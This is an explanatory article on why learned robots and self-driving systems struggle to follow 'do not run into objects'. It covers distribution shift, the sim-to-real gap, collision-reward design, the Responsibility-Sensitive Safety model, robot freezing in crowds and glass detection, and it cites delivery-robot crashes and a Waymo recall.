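# Applying the rule "do not run into objects" in the real world: why it is hard for learned systems

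## How machines learn to avoid collisions, and what distribution shift is

Collision avoidance means moving a machine through a space without hitting what is in it. For a long time engineers handled it with explicit rules, such as braking when the nearest obstacle is closer than a set distance. Many machines now learn the behaviour by practising in simulation or by copying recordings of human operators. The change is recent in commercial service. Serve Robotics, a San Francisco company with more than 2,000 delivery robots on American pavements, relied on hand-coded navigation until it introduced a learned model in December 2026. The company credits the model with a third fewer human interventions and speeds more than 50% higher in crowded places, according to Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*.

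A typical weakness of learned behaviour is that the machine learns it in a limited set of situations and then has to work in others. Researchers call the difference between the two *distribution shift*. Because of it, a robot can pass thousands of practice runs and still drive into a bus shelter.

### One instruction, two recipients

Suppose someone tells a person and a small wheeled delivery robot "do not run into objects" on a pavement that is new to both. Without noticing, the person fills in much that the instruction leaves out. They know that a clean, nearly invisible glass panel is an object and that a dark shadow with sharp edges is not. They also know that a dog and its owner probably have a lead stretched between them, and that wet leaves require an earlier stop. Finally, they assume that the errand still matters, although they could obey the instruction by standing still forever.

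The robot has none of this until someone supplies it through code or training. Its designers have to decide what counts as an object, which sensors will detect it, and how much delay is acceptable for safety. They also have to estimate how people are likely to move and account for the robot's brakes, which are the easiest part to quantify.

Let the robot travel at v = 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Let t = 0.2 s pass between the moment an obstacle shows up in the sensor data and the moment the brakes act, and let the brakes then slow the robot by b = 1.5 m/s². During the delay it covers vt = 0.3 m. Braking to rest takes v/b = 1 s at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b) = 0.75 m. So

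stopping distance = vt + v²/(2b) = 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 m.

An obstacle that the robot first detects at 1 m is already too close, unless the robot can steer around it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so even a modest increase in speed makes the stopping distance much longer. Coco Robotics, another delivery company, gives its robots' top speed as about 5 miles per hour (2.2 m/s) in Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. At that speed, one and a half times as fast, a robot with the same delay and brakes would need about 2.1 m to stop, which is twice the distance.

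### Learning from practice and from recordings

A *policy* is the learned function that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. He, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained one for pavement robots in *From Seeing to Experiencing*. The *observation* is what the policy receives, in this case the last few camera frames and the coordinates of the destination. The *action* is what the policy outputs, here a point a short way ahead, which a simpler controller converts into wheel speeds. The *state* is everything that is true of the scene, including the pedestrian hidden behind a van and the grip of the tyres, and the robot never has all of it. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens, here +2,000 for reaching the goal and −200 for a collision, plus some much smaller terms.

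In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Early attempts are mostly bad, so the robot usually practises in a *simulator*, where crashes do no damage. This program computes how the robot would move and what its sensors would register. *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents URBAN-SIM, a simulator for pavement robots. It joins street blocks, divides the ground into pavements, crossings and plazas, and adds slopes and stairs. It then places objects from a library of more than 15,000 3D models and adds pedestrians and cyclists who react to the robot. One graphics processor can run 256 such scenes at once.

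*Imitation learning* needs no reward. He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, started from 3,040 one-minute recordings of Coco robots on pavements in several American cities. Training adjusts the policy π to reduce the loss −log π(a | o), where o is a recorded observation and a is the action the robot took. The loss is large when the policy gives that action a low probability. It has no term for collisions, so the policy learns "do not run into objects" only to the extent that the recordings show robots avoiding them.

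Many developers use imitation and reinforcement learning in sequence. The 2025 policy first learned to imitate about 100 hours of navigation recordings, then trained in simulation with reinforcement learning. In tests on 25 real courses with five runs each, the simulation training raised the wheeled robot's success rate from 32% to 51%.

### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the *partially observable Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that the machine receives readings from the state rather than the state itself. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a list of seven items, M = (S, A, T, R, Z, O, γ).

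| Symbol | Name | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | Every possible arrangement of robot, pavement, people and objects |
| A | Actions | Every movement command the robot can carry out |
| T | Transition dynamics | How the next state follows from the present one and the action, for example how quickly braking slows the robot |
| R | Reward function | The score for taking an action in a state |
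| Z | Observations | Every possible set of camera images and other readings |
| O | Observation model | Which readings a given state produces |
| γ | Discount factor | A number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie |

Because the robot cannot read the state directly, it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state given everything it has sensed and done so far. The policy maps that belief to an action. The best policy is the one that maximises the expected discounted return,

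J(π) = E [ Σ γᵏ R(sₖ, aₖ) ],

where k counts time steps and E denotes the average over everything that might happen. He and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in 2025. A collision worth −200 that lies 100 steps ahead then counts as about −73 in the present decision.

Partial observability can leave a robot unable to tell a clear path from a blocked one, however much it is trained. Empty pavement and the same pavement with a clean pane of glass across it are different states, but they can produce almost the same image. On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), the company's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at once and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's own video. If the two images are identical and the policy has no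 other information, it must either brake in both cases or drive on in both.

The remedies change other parts of the model. Because sound does not pass through glass, Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which changes O. Serve programmed its robots to slow down near bus shelters, which uses knowledge of the place that is not in the image.

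### Four kinds of distribution shift

During training, a policy encounters some situations often, some rarely and most never. These frequencies make up the training distribution, and distribution shift is any difference between it and the distribution the machine encounters in use. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) lists observations, histories, task context, dynamics and rewards as things that can differ. Training adjusts a policy only where it has examples. Elsewhere the policy still returns an action, but nothing guarantees that the action is sensible. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of varying the number of distinct simulated scenes used for training. On a task with stationary obstacles, the policy succeeded in 5.1% of runs when trained on one scene and 83.2% when trained on 1,024.

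**New appearance.** The robot practised in daylight and now meets the same kind of pavement at dusk. The right action is the same, but the pixels are different. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) calls such a change visual, and reserves "behavioural" for changes that alter the best action. Visual changes can still make robots fail more often. In *Mask World Model* (2026), researchers trained robot policies on 50 demonstrations per task, such as putting bread in a basket, and then changed the background, the lighting or the colours. The best policy kept only 62% of its normal success rate. Weather can also change how glass looks. Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's dean of engineering, pointed out that winter dirt makes a shelter easier to detect and that a rainstorm can make the same pane transparent.

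A more serious case followed in Tallinn on 26 October 2026, when a Starship Technologies robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light and collided with a city bus (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. That explanation fits a shift in appearance but does not establish that the robot's training lacked such scenes.

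**The physics can change.** Wet leaves halve the robot's braking to 0.75 m/s², which raises its stopping distance from 1.05 m to 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8 m. The camera image may hardly change, but the robot now has to brake earlier. A check on the images could miss this kind of shift, and the first sign may be that the robot slows less than it should. Worn brakes have the same effect on a dry day.

**New frequencies of familiar events.** Suppose the robot trained in a suburb where somebody steps across its path once in 50 trips, and it mishandles 1% of those encounters. It then fails once in 5,000 trips. In a station forecourt with ten encounters per trip, it would fail once in ten trips, although neither the policy nor the pedestrians' behavior has changed. The robot also had little practice with these encounters in the suburb. He et al. (2026) found this imbalance in the Coco recordings, where straightforward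 driving dominated, and discarded some of it to give turns and stops more weight.

**Events absent from training.** Coco said that its Chicago crash, two days after Serve's, was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. At the reference robot's speed, 3,040 minutes of recordings cover about 170 miles. If such a crash happens once in a million miles, the chance that the recordings contain one is roughly 1 in 6,000. An event missing from 170 miles of driving may still appear many times in a whole fleet's records. Kumar uses the term "edge cases", borrowed from self-driving cars, for situations that developers and simulators have not yet modelled. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe a dangerous kind of edge case in which a rare event carries a very large penalty, but a learning system may treat it as impossible because it has never encountered one.

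A policy can also cause a shift itself, even on the street where its training data was collected. A small steering error takes the robot nearer the kerb than the human operator ever went. The view from there is unfamiliar, so the next action is a little worse, and the errors build on each other. Researchers call this *covariate shift*, and it is the main reason He and colleagues added reinforcement learning to imitation in 2025.

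### The reality gap and the performance gap

For a policy that learned in simulation, one distribution shift is certain, because no simulator reproduces the world exactly. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one it stands for. Aljalbout and colleagues divide it mainly into a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

G_dyn = E [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

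G_perc = E [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

D is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each state and action, the first line compares where the simulator predicts the robot will end up with where it does end up, then averages the difference over the states and actions that occur in reality. The second line does the same for sensor readings. In *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Liu distinguishes mismatch caused by wrong values, such as too much friction, from mismatch caused by effects that the simulator omits.

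The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy. It is the difference between that policy's expected return in simulation and in the real world:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

This gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. A simulator might give the robot its normal braking of 1.5 m/s², while the real pavement is covered in wet leaves and allows only half that, 0.75 m/s². If one policy commands braking 2 m from a wall and another at 1.2 m, both stop in simulation, with 0.95 m and 0.15 m to spare. On the real pavement, the first needs 1.8 m and stops 0.2 m short of the wall. The second travels 0.3 m during the delay, has 0.9 m left, and hits the wall at about 0.95 m/s.

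Suppose every run includes such a wall, a robot that stops in time goes on to reach its goal, and only the +2,000 and the −200 count, without discounting. The cautious policy then has a performance gap of zero and the late-braking one has a gap of 2,200, even though both use the same simulator and meet the same leaves. This is why Aljalbout and colleagues hold that exact replication of the world is not achievable, and is not necessary if the policy is robust to the differences.

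A simulator's mismatch with the real world can also be small on average and still cause collisions. A simulator might be accurate except that it draws all glass as frosted. Averaged over a day's driving, the mismatch is tiny, but a policy trained in that simulator could drive into every clear pane it meets. Reinforcement learning makes such failures more likely because it can find and exploit errors in the simulator.

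A small performance gap does not prove that a robot is safe, however. Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of transfer as minimising G_perf, but a robot that stays parked would literally meet this aim, as would one that crashes equally often in simulation and reality. The real return must also be good. Published results seldom let readers calculate the gap by simply subtracting real performance from simulated performance. For example, the 2025 policy of He and colleagues succeeded on 82% of empty simulated courses and 57% of simulated courses with stationary obstacles, but its 51% real-world success rate came from different courses. The simulated tests could also count a run with one or two collisions as a success.

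### Three causes of a collision

When a machine trained to avoid collisions hits something, its designers may have set the wrong objective, it may have perceived the scene incorrectly, or the response it learned may not have carried over to new conditions. Each cause has a different remedy, so it is useful to know which one occurred.

A machine with a wrong objective does what its reward favours, and the result is still bad. For example, a reward that penalises only driving into things does not penalise pulling out in front of a bus. In Tallinn, the driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell and were injured, a harm that "do not run into objects" does not cover. Starship attributes that collision to a misread signal, though, and the Serve crash was also a case of misreading. Serve's navigation code was still hand-written at the time, so its crash is evidence about sensing but provides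 little evidence about learned driving. The late-braking policy failed on wet leaves only because its learned response did not carry over. The robot detected the wall at the correct distance, its reward penalised hitting it, and it braked exactly as it had learned to.

Investigators can find which cause was responsible by replaying the event under its real conditions and giving the policy the true positions of everything around the robot. If the robot now stops in time, misreading its surroundings caused the crash. If it still collides, they can compare the reward for what it did with the reward for stopping. A higher reward for colliding suggests a flaw in the objective. If stopping earns more, the evidence suggests that the policy learned the wrong response.

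Real crashes do not always fit a single category. A human operator was in charge of the decision when Coco's robot broke the shelter glass on 24 March 2026. Carl Hansen, a vice president of the company, said that muted light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect and that the operator had chosen to go around a post by driving through the shelter. Coco has since told its operators never to take a robot through a bus shelter, even if the way looks clear. This keeps robots out of a place where they could hit glass they fail to detect, but it does not improve the sensors.

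## Writing the rule as a quantity to optimise

Before a machine can learn "do not run into objects", someone has to turn the rule into numbers. In the reward that He and colleagues gave their pavement policy in 2025, one arrival earns more points than nine collisions lose, which is not what anyone means when they give a person the same instruction. Designers have five main ways to write the rule.

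| Way of stating the rule | Formula | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | −x for any collision | x |
| Penalty scaled by speed | −x(v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v | x, and how steeply the penalty rises with speed |
| Penalty on time to collision | −1/TTC while TTC is below a threshold | The threshold, and the weight of this term against the others |
| Constraint | Maximise J(π) subject to E[collisions] ≤ d | d |
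| Formal safe distance | Keep the gap above a calculated minimum | A response time and three limits on acceleration and braking |

### Penalties for hitting and nearly hitting

The simplest approach is to give a fixed penalty for any collision. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that this penalises a low-speed bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The number is also hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of every other reward. Some designers vary the penalty according to what the car hits. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected the rewards used in ten driving papers. One subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree or a pole.

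Another of the ten used −1,000(v² + 0.5), where v is the vehicle's speed at impact in metres per second. The late-braking delivery robot that hit the wall at 0.95 m/s on wet leaves would lose about 1,400 points. At its full speed of 1.5 m/s, it would lose 2,750. The energy of an impact also grows with the square of speed, so the formula is a fair guide to harm when the obstacle stands still, but it works badly when the obstacle is moving. A robot that rolls in front of a bus and stops there has v = 0 and loses only 500 points, however fast the bus is going. A penalty on the damage itself would cover that case, but Abouelazm and colleagues note that damage is extremely difficult to calculate outside a simulator.

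*Time to collision*, or TTC, is the gap divided by the closing speed. A robot that approaches a wall at 1.5 m/s has 2 s left at 3 m and 0.7 s left at 1.05 m, the last point at which it can begin to react and still stop. With a penalty of 1/TTC, it would lose 0.5 points per step at 3 m and 1.4 at 1.05 m. The penalty therefore rises well before contact, and the learner loses points for a near miss even if nothing touches. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a term like this with a collision penalty that depends on severity. However, TTC misses the danger when two cars travel nose to tail at the same speed, because they have no closing speed and their TTC is infinite until the front one brakes.

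Penalising near misses is an example of *reward shaping*, which means rewarding not only a good result but also behaviour that usually leads to it. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they examined used it. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied most closely discussed such a guarantee.

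A policy can nonetheless learn to avoid collisions mainly from shaping. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), the car receives a score at every step that reflects the risk around it, or a large penalty if it crashes. The policy still learned to drive safely when the researchers set the penalty to zero. A crash still lowered the car's total score in that test, because the car earned nothing afterwards.

### An audit of driving rewards

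Knox and colleagues also used the rewards they had collected to compare the total points for two cases. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose to leave the car parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the comparison, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher.

The reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019 is one of the seven. It subtracted 10 points for a collision and 0.1 points for every tenth of a second, to encourage the car to reach its goal quickly. A car that stood still for the full 50 seconds of a run lost 50 points, so it would lose fewer points by crashing at once. Another came with CARLA, a driving simulator, in 2017. It gave one point per metre of progress and, by Knox and colleagues' account, subtracted only 0.00002 points for the worst possible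 damage, which the car could regain by moving 0.02 mm towards its goal.

A penalty that looks strict can still be too weak to rule out frequent crashes. One of the two rewards that passed, from a 2018 paper on junctions with blocked views, gave 1 point for getting across, took off 10 for a collision and took off 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that waited out the 60-second limit therefore lost 3 points. A car that crashed on roughly a third of its attempts would have scored about as well as one that never set off.

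Knox and colleagues judged such figures by calculating how many kilometres a car would have to drive per crash for driving and parking to score the same. They compared the results with police-reported crashes in the United States. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose crash rate the researchers estimated at 37 times the normal rate for that age. Under the strictest reward, driving still scored higher than parking for a car that crashed almost 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

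The audit covers only papers from 2017 to 2020, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards. It also assessed the rewards rather than the driving, and a trained car may drive more safely than its reward requires. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. This can hide a flaw in the reward on the test course, and the flaw may then show up elsewhere. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues still found rewards that ignored the driving context and combined conflicting aims poorly, and they called for a framework to validate rewards.

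### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a reward function gives a car 10 points per kilometre, deducts 100 for a crash and gives nothing for staying parked. If the car crashes once every 10 km, it earns 100 points for every 100 it loses, so driving and parking score the same. This crash rate is the *indifference point*. A policy that crashes every 11 km scores higher than one that stays parked. To move the indifference point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer has to raise the penalty to 10 × 1,000,000 = 10 million points.

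Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would make the penalty less of a guess. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, a figure used to price small changes in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. If each kilometre driven were worth a total of $1 to everyone involved, driving would score the same as staying parked at a rate of one death per 11.6 million km.

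Penalties of this size make training difficult because they increase the variance of the score, as *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains. A crash with probability p and a penalty of r points lowers the average score by pr. When the other rewards are around 1, r has to be much larger than 1/p, or the learner may gain more from reckless driving than it loses in crashes. But the variance, which measures how widely the score scatters around its average, grows roughly as pr².

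Estimating the average score takes far more driving with the larger of the two penalties above. Assume that each penalty is at its own indifference point and that every kilometre is a separate trial. With a crash every 10 km and a penalty of 100, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 30 points per kilometre, so it takes about 900 km of driving to estimate the average score to within about 1 point. With a crash every million kilometres and a penalty of 10 million, the standard deviation is 10,000 points, and the same precision takes about 100 million km.

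The learner also needs to estimate how the average changes when the policy changes, which is harder than estimating the average itself. It will drive a million kilometres, on average, before its first crash. The type of algorithm that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyse scales each adjustment to the policy by the total score of the run. The penalty therefore has no effect for most of training, and then one crash produces a very large correction against every action in that run, including the sensible ones. Practising in a simulator does not reduce the variance of these adjustments.

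An untrained policy crashes all the time, so a huge penalty teaches it to stop moving. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the final objective is as strict as the designer intended. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. They left it to others to show that this works in practice. Gradually raising the penalty also helps less late in training, because by the time the penalty reaches 10 million, crashes are rare again and the score is as noisy as before.

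### Constraints

With a constraint, the designer no longer has to say how many kilometres a crash is worth. The task becomes

maximise J(π) subject to E[number of collisions] ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return from everything except collisions. A limit of one collision per million kilometres means the same thing whether a kilometre earns 10 points or 1,000. Algorithms for this kind of problem often use an adjustable penalty, which rises while the policy collides more often than d allows and falls when it collides less. The designer is spared the guess, but the learner still has to estimate a one-in-a-million rate from experience. And since the limit applies to an average, it permits some collisions.

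A stricter approach is to rule out individual actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) compared an ordinary learner, which lost points for collisions, with one that could choose only from actions already classed as acceptable. The restricted learner had no collisions. An agent that picked acceptable actions at random also had none, but it was very inefficient. The safety evidently came from the restriction, and learning made the car quicker.

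In 2016 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argued for putting the hard limits outside the learned part. In their design, the learned policy chooses a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to give way to. A planner that does not learn turns those choices into a path, and it rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another car, though what distance counted as too close was still an open question. They tried the design on simulated cars merging from both sides of a road, and described the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

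### From "never collide" to "never cause a collision"

A year later, the same three researchers, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed an answer in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They rejected "never collide" as impossible, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on all sides, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. It could avoid such positions only by staying parked. Their goal was instead a car that never *causes* a collision and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They took the idea from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The resulting model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), converts "reasonable care" into distances and required responses.

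The simplest case is a single lane with a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f. The rear car has to leave enough room for the worst reasonably foreseeable case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car may still be accelerating at up to a during its response time ρ. It then brakes at b, which is gentler than B.

- During the response time the rear car covers v_rρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v_r + aρ.
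- Braking from that speed to rest takes another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b).
- The front car covers v_f²/(2B) before it stops.

The initial gap has to make up the difference:

safe gap = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Comparing the two stopping points is enough. Once the cars reach the same speed, the front one slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap must therefore come either at the very start or at the very end. For a stationary obstacle and a robot that does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance of the delivery robot.

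Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 m. A penalty on time to collision would be zero here even at a gap of 2 m, because the gap is not shrinking.

RSS also defines a *proper response* for when the gap becomes too short. The rear car may accelerate by no more than a during the response time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. A proof by induction shows that the rear car then never hits the front one unless the front one brakes harder than B or reverses. The proof starts from a safe gap. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and when it does, it equals the formula's minimum. By the definition of that minimum, the proper response prevents contact until the gap is safe again or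 the rear car has stopped. The argument then repeats from there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a similar minimum for sideways distance, and they count a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short. If a collision follows, the driver who failed to respond properly is responsible. A car rammed from behind has therefore been in a collision without breaking the rule. Under the model, a car must also take care where the view is limited, and it must avoid an accident that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every car on a multi-lane road follows the basic rules.

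The guarantee depends on the values chosen for its constants. If a wet road halves the rear car's braking to 2 m/s², the safe gap in the example grows from 25.7 m to 57.7 m. If the rear car has to allow for the front car stopping instantly (B = ∞), it needs 39.8 m even on a dry road, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that driving this defensively would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that few people would want to use a car that kept the same worst-case distance on icy hills and flat dry roads. It proposes dividing driving conditions into many small regions and proving safety in each.

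The proof also assumes correct measurements, and a car that has not detected a pane of glass cannot calculate its gap to the glass. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, adds that the single-lane proof depends on a restriction of the scenario labelled "no comet". As of 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no reinforcement-learning work that had built RSS into its reward. They describe RSS as an extra layer on top of a vehicle's planner.

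### The robot that will not move

A stationary robot satisfies any of these rules, so making them strict enough will produce a robot that doesn't move. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described how this happens in crowds and named it the *freezing robot problem*. Once the environment is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops.

Suppose a robot predicts each pedestrian's position separately, and its uncertainty grows by half a metre to either side for every second it looks ahead. Three seconds ahead, each pedestrian could be anywhere in a band 3 m wide. In the robot's calculations, two people walking side by side can then block a 6 m corridor. Trautman and Krause found that better predictions of each individual do not solve the problem. In a dense crowd there may be no gap until somebody makes room, so the robot has to account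 for people moving for it as it moves for them.

Freezing is not especially safe. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) cites a six-month cafeteria study in which a robot that treated people's movements as independent of its own halted frequently and was three times less safe.

The opposite mistake is to expect too much cooperation from pedestrians. Trautman and Patel tested planners on 242 runs based on recordings of a real crowd. Two methods that had produced no collisions in simulation were each unsafe in 17% of these runs. Trautman and Patel attribute this to simulated pedestrians giving way too readily. The recordings may instead understate cooperation, because recorded pedestrians cannot step aside for the robot.

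Freezing is still a problem in 2026. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) reports that ORCA, a classical planner in which all agents share the work of avoiding collisions, stays very safe in dense crowds but often gets stuck because it has no collision-free velocity left. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a learned policy picks a group of pedestrians to follow and a conventional controller handles close-range avoidance. This considerably reduced freezing, while the methods it was compared with tended to get stuck in oncoming crowds.

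### The 2024 utility-pole recall

A vehicle that stopped for every plastic bag would also be of little use. One way to prevent this is to estimate how much damage hitting each object would do and ignore the harmless ones, but this works only if the estimates are right.

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The car was damaged, but it had no passengers and nobody was hurt. The Robot Report quoted Waymo as saying that its software update corrected an error that "assigns a low damage score" to the pole. On that account alone, the crash looks like a simple case of a badly weighted penalty.

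Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator, gives a more complicated account. It lists four conditions that all had to hold for a collision of this type to occur. The pole or similar object had to be within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the surface the car could drive on. The perception system had to give the object a low damage score. The object had to be in the car's intended path, and there had to be nothing else near it that the car would have avoided anyway.

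The crash therefore required both the low score and the missing road edge on the map. Waymo corrected both, and by 6 June all 672 affected vehicles had the new software and map. The filing does not connect the score to a training reward, and the field for the cause of the defect reads "not reported". But the filing does place the score in the perception system, so the fault arose when the car assessed the pole, before it had to weigh a collision against anything else.

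## Deciding what counts as an object and how much room to give it

A driving system needs some rating like the damage score of the Phoenix pole, because the "objects" in "do not run into objects" are not a physical category. Tall grass and a drifting plastic bag are solid, but a vehicle can usually drive through them. A chain across a driveway fills almost no space and a clean window reflects very little light, yet a vehicle must not hit either. A flooded lane has nothing standing in it, but a car that enters it can lose control, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

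What counts as an object also depends on the robot. Robotics researchers use the word *traversability* for a particular robot's ability to cross a particular piece of ground while staying in an acceptable state. *FLINT* (2026), which estimates traversability with a single camera, gives the example of brush that one robot can crush but a smaller one cannot. Robots must also avoid some ground they could easily cross, such as the flower beds mentioned in *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025).

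### What the sensors return

Many robots measure distance with *lidar*, which times the reflections of laser pulses. If too little light comes back, the robot gets no measurement. Lidar can detect glass from its mirror-like reflections, but *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that this works reliably only in favourable conditions, such as at close range and nearly head-on. A robot driving alongside a glass shop front is too far from most of the pane and views it at too steep an angle. Lidar also often misses low obstacles, according to *Depth-Aware Path Planning and Collision Avoidance for Robotic Nursing Assistants* (2026).

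Adding a camera gives limited help with glass, because the image of a pane mostly shows the scene behind it or a reflection. *GlassGuard* (2026) notes that software which estimates the pane's distance from such an image can put an obstacle where the way is clear. GlassGuard instead looks for straight structural lines in the lidar points around the glass, works out where a pane could fit, and checks its angle against the camera's view before adding it to the map. This still depends on finding the right structure, since what looks like a window frame may belong to something behind the glass.

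Other sensors cover some of the gaps. *Saranga* (2026), from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, tested an ultrasound sensor on a palm-sized drone using walls of clear plastic film less than 0.02 mm thick, which even radar at 76–81 GHz could not detect. But extra sensors add cost and complexity, and many are too slow or too coarse for navigation. The drone in *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) deliberately and gently touches surfaces that its camera has picked out as possible glass. A rule against all contact would prevent it from finding out where the glass is.

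### Classes, occupied space and experience

The readings then have to become a map of what to avoid. Developers have three main ways to do this, and many combine them.

**Detecting a fixed list of classes.** People draw boxes around objects from a fixed list of classes, such as cars, pedestrians and bicycles, in many recordings, and a neural network learns to reproduce the boxes. For each detection, the network returns a box, a class from the list and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Classes help to predict movement, since a parked car may pull out but a litter bin will not. However, a sofa in the road may get the wrong class or no box. Lengthening the list does not fully solve this, because nobody can foresee every kind of unusual object, as *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) argues.

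Occupancy software divides the space around the vehicle into small cubes and estimates whether each one is filled, so a sofa counts as an obstacle even if the software can't identify it. Many systems also assign a class to each filled cube, and the Occ3D-Waymo benchmark used in *ODG* (2025) includes a catch-all class called "General Object". A robot that relied on occupancy alone would also stop at the edge of a meadow, because tall grass fills space too.

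Occupancy maps can also turn a sensor's blind spot into apparent certainty. In a classic version, each cube has odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is filled. Suppose each laser pulse that reflects from the cube multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each pulse that passes through multiplies them by 2/3. The odds start at 1, and ten pulses pass through a pane of glass:

odds = (2/3)¹⁰ = 0.017, so p = 1.7%.

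If the eleventh pulse reflects, p rises only to 3.9%. The calculation treats the first ten pulses as independent evidence of empty space, although all ten passed through for the same reason.

A robot can also learn from where it has already driven. Software traces the robot's path onto camera images recorded earlier in the drive and labels the ground the robot later crossed as traversable. A network then learns to predict these labels from appearance, so it can recognize that tall grass is passable without anyone labelling grass by hand. The system in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) keeps learning as it drives, and on two kinds of robot it chose paths that took less effort.

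The labels have gaps, however, because ground that the robot never crossed may be dangerous or merely unvisited. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling* therefore uses lidar to mark hazards such as steep steps, so that the robot can learn about them without falling. The meaning of "traversable" also varies with the method. According to *FLINT*, it can mean a point where a robot's foot landed safely, a stretch that a robot drove without crashing, or anything that looks like ground already crossed. If a heavy robot labels brush as traversable, the label will mislead a lighter robot trained on the same data.

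Some questions have no answer in the training data. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut imagines a coffee-making robot that trained only on uncluttered worktops and then encounters a vase. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Plaut recommends training such a robot to recognise when it is uncertain, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

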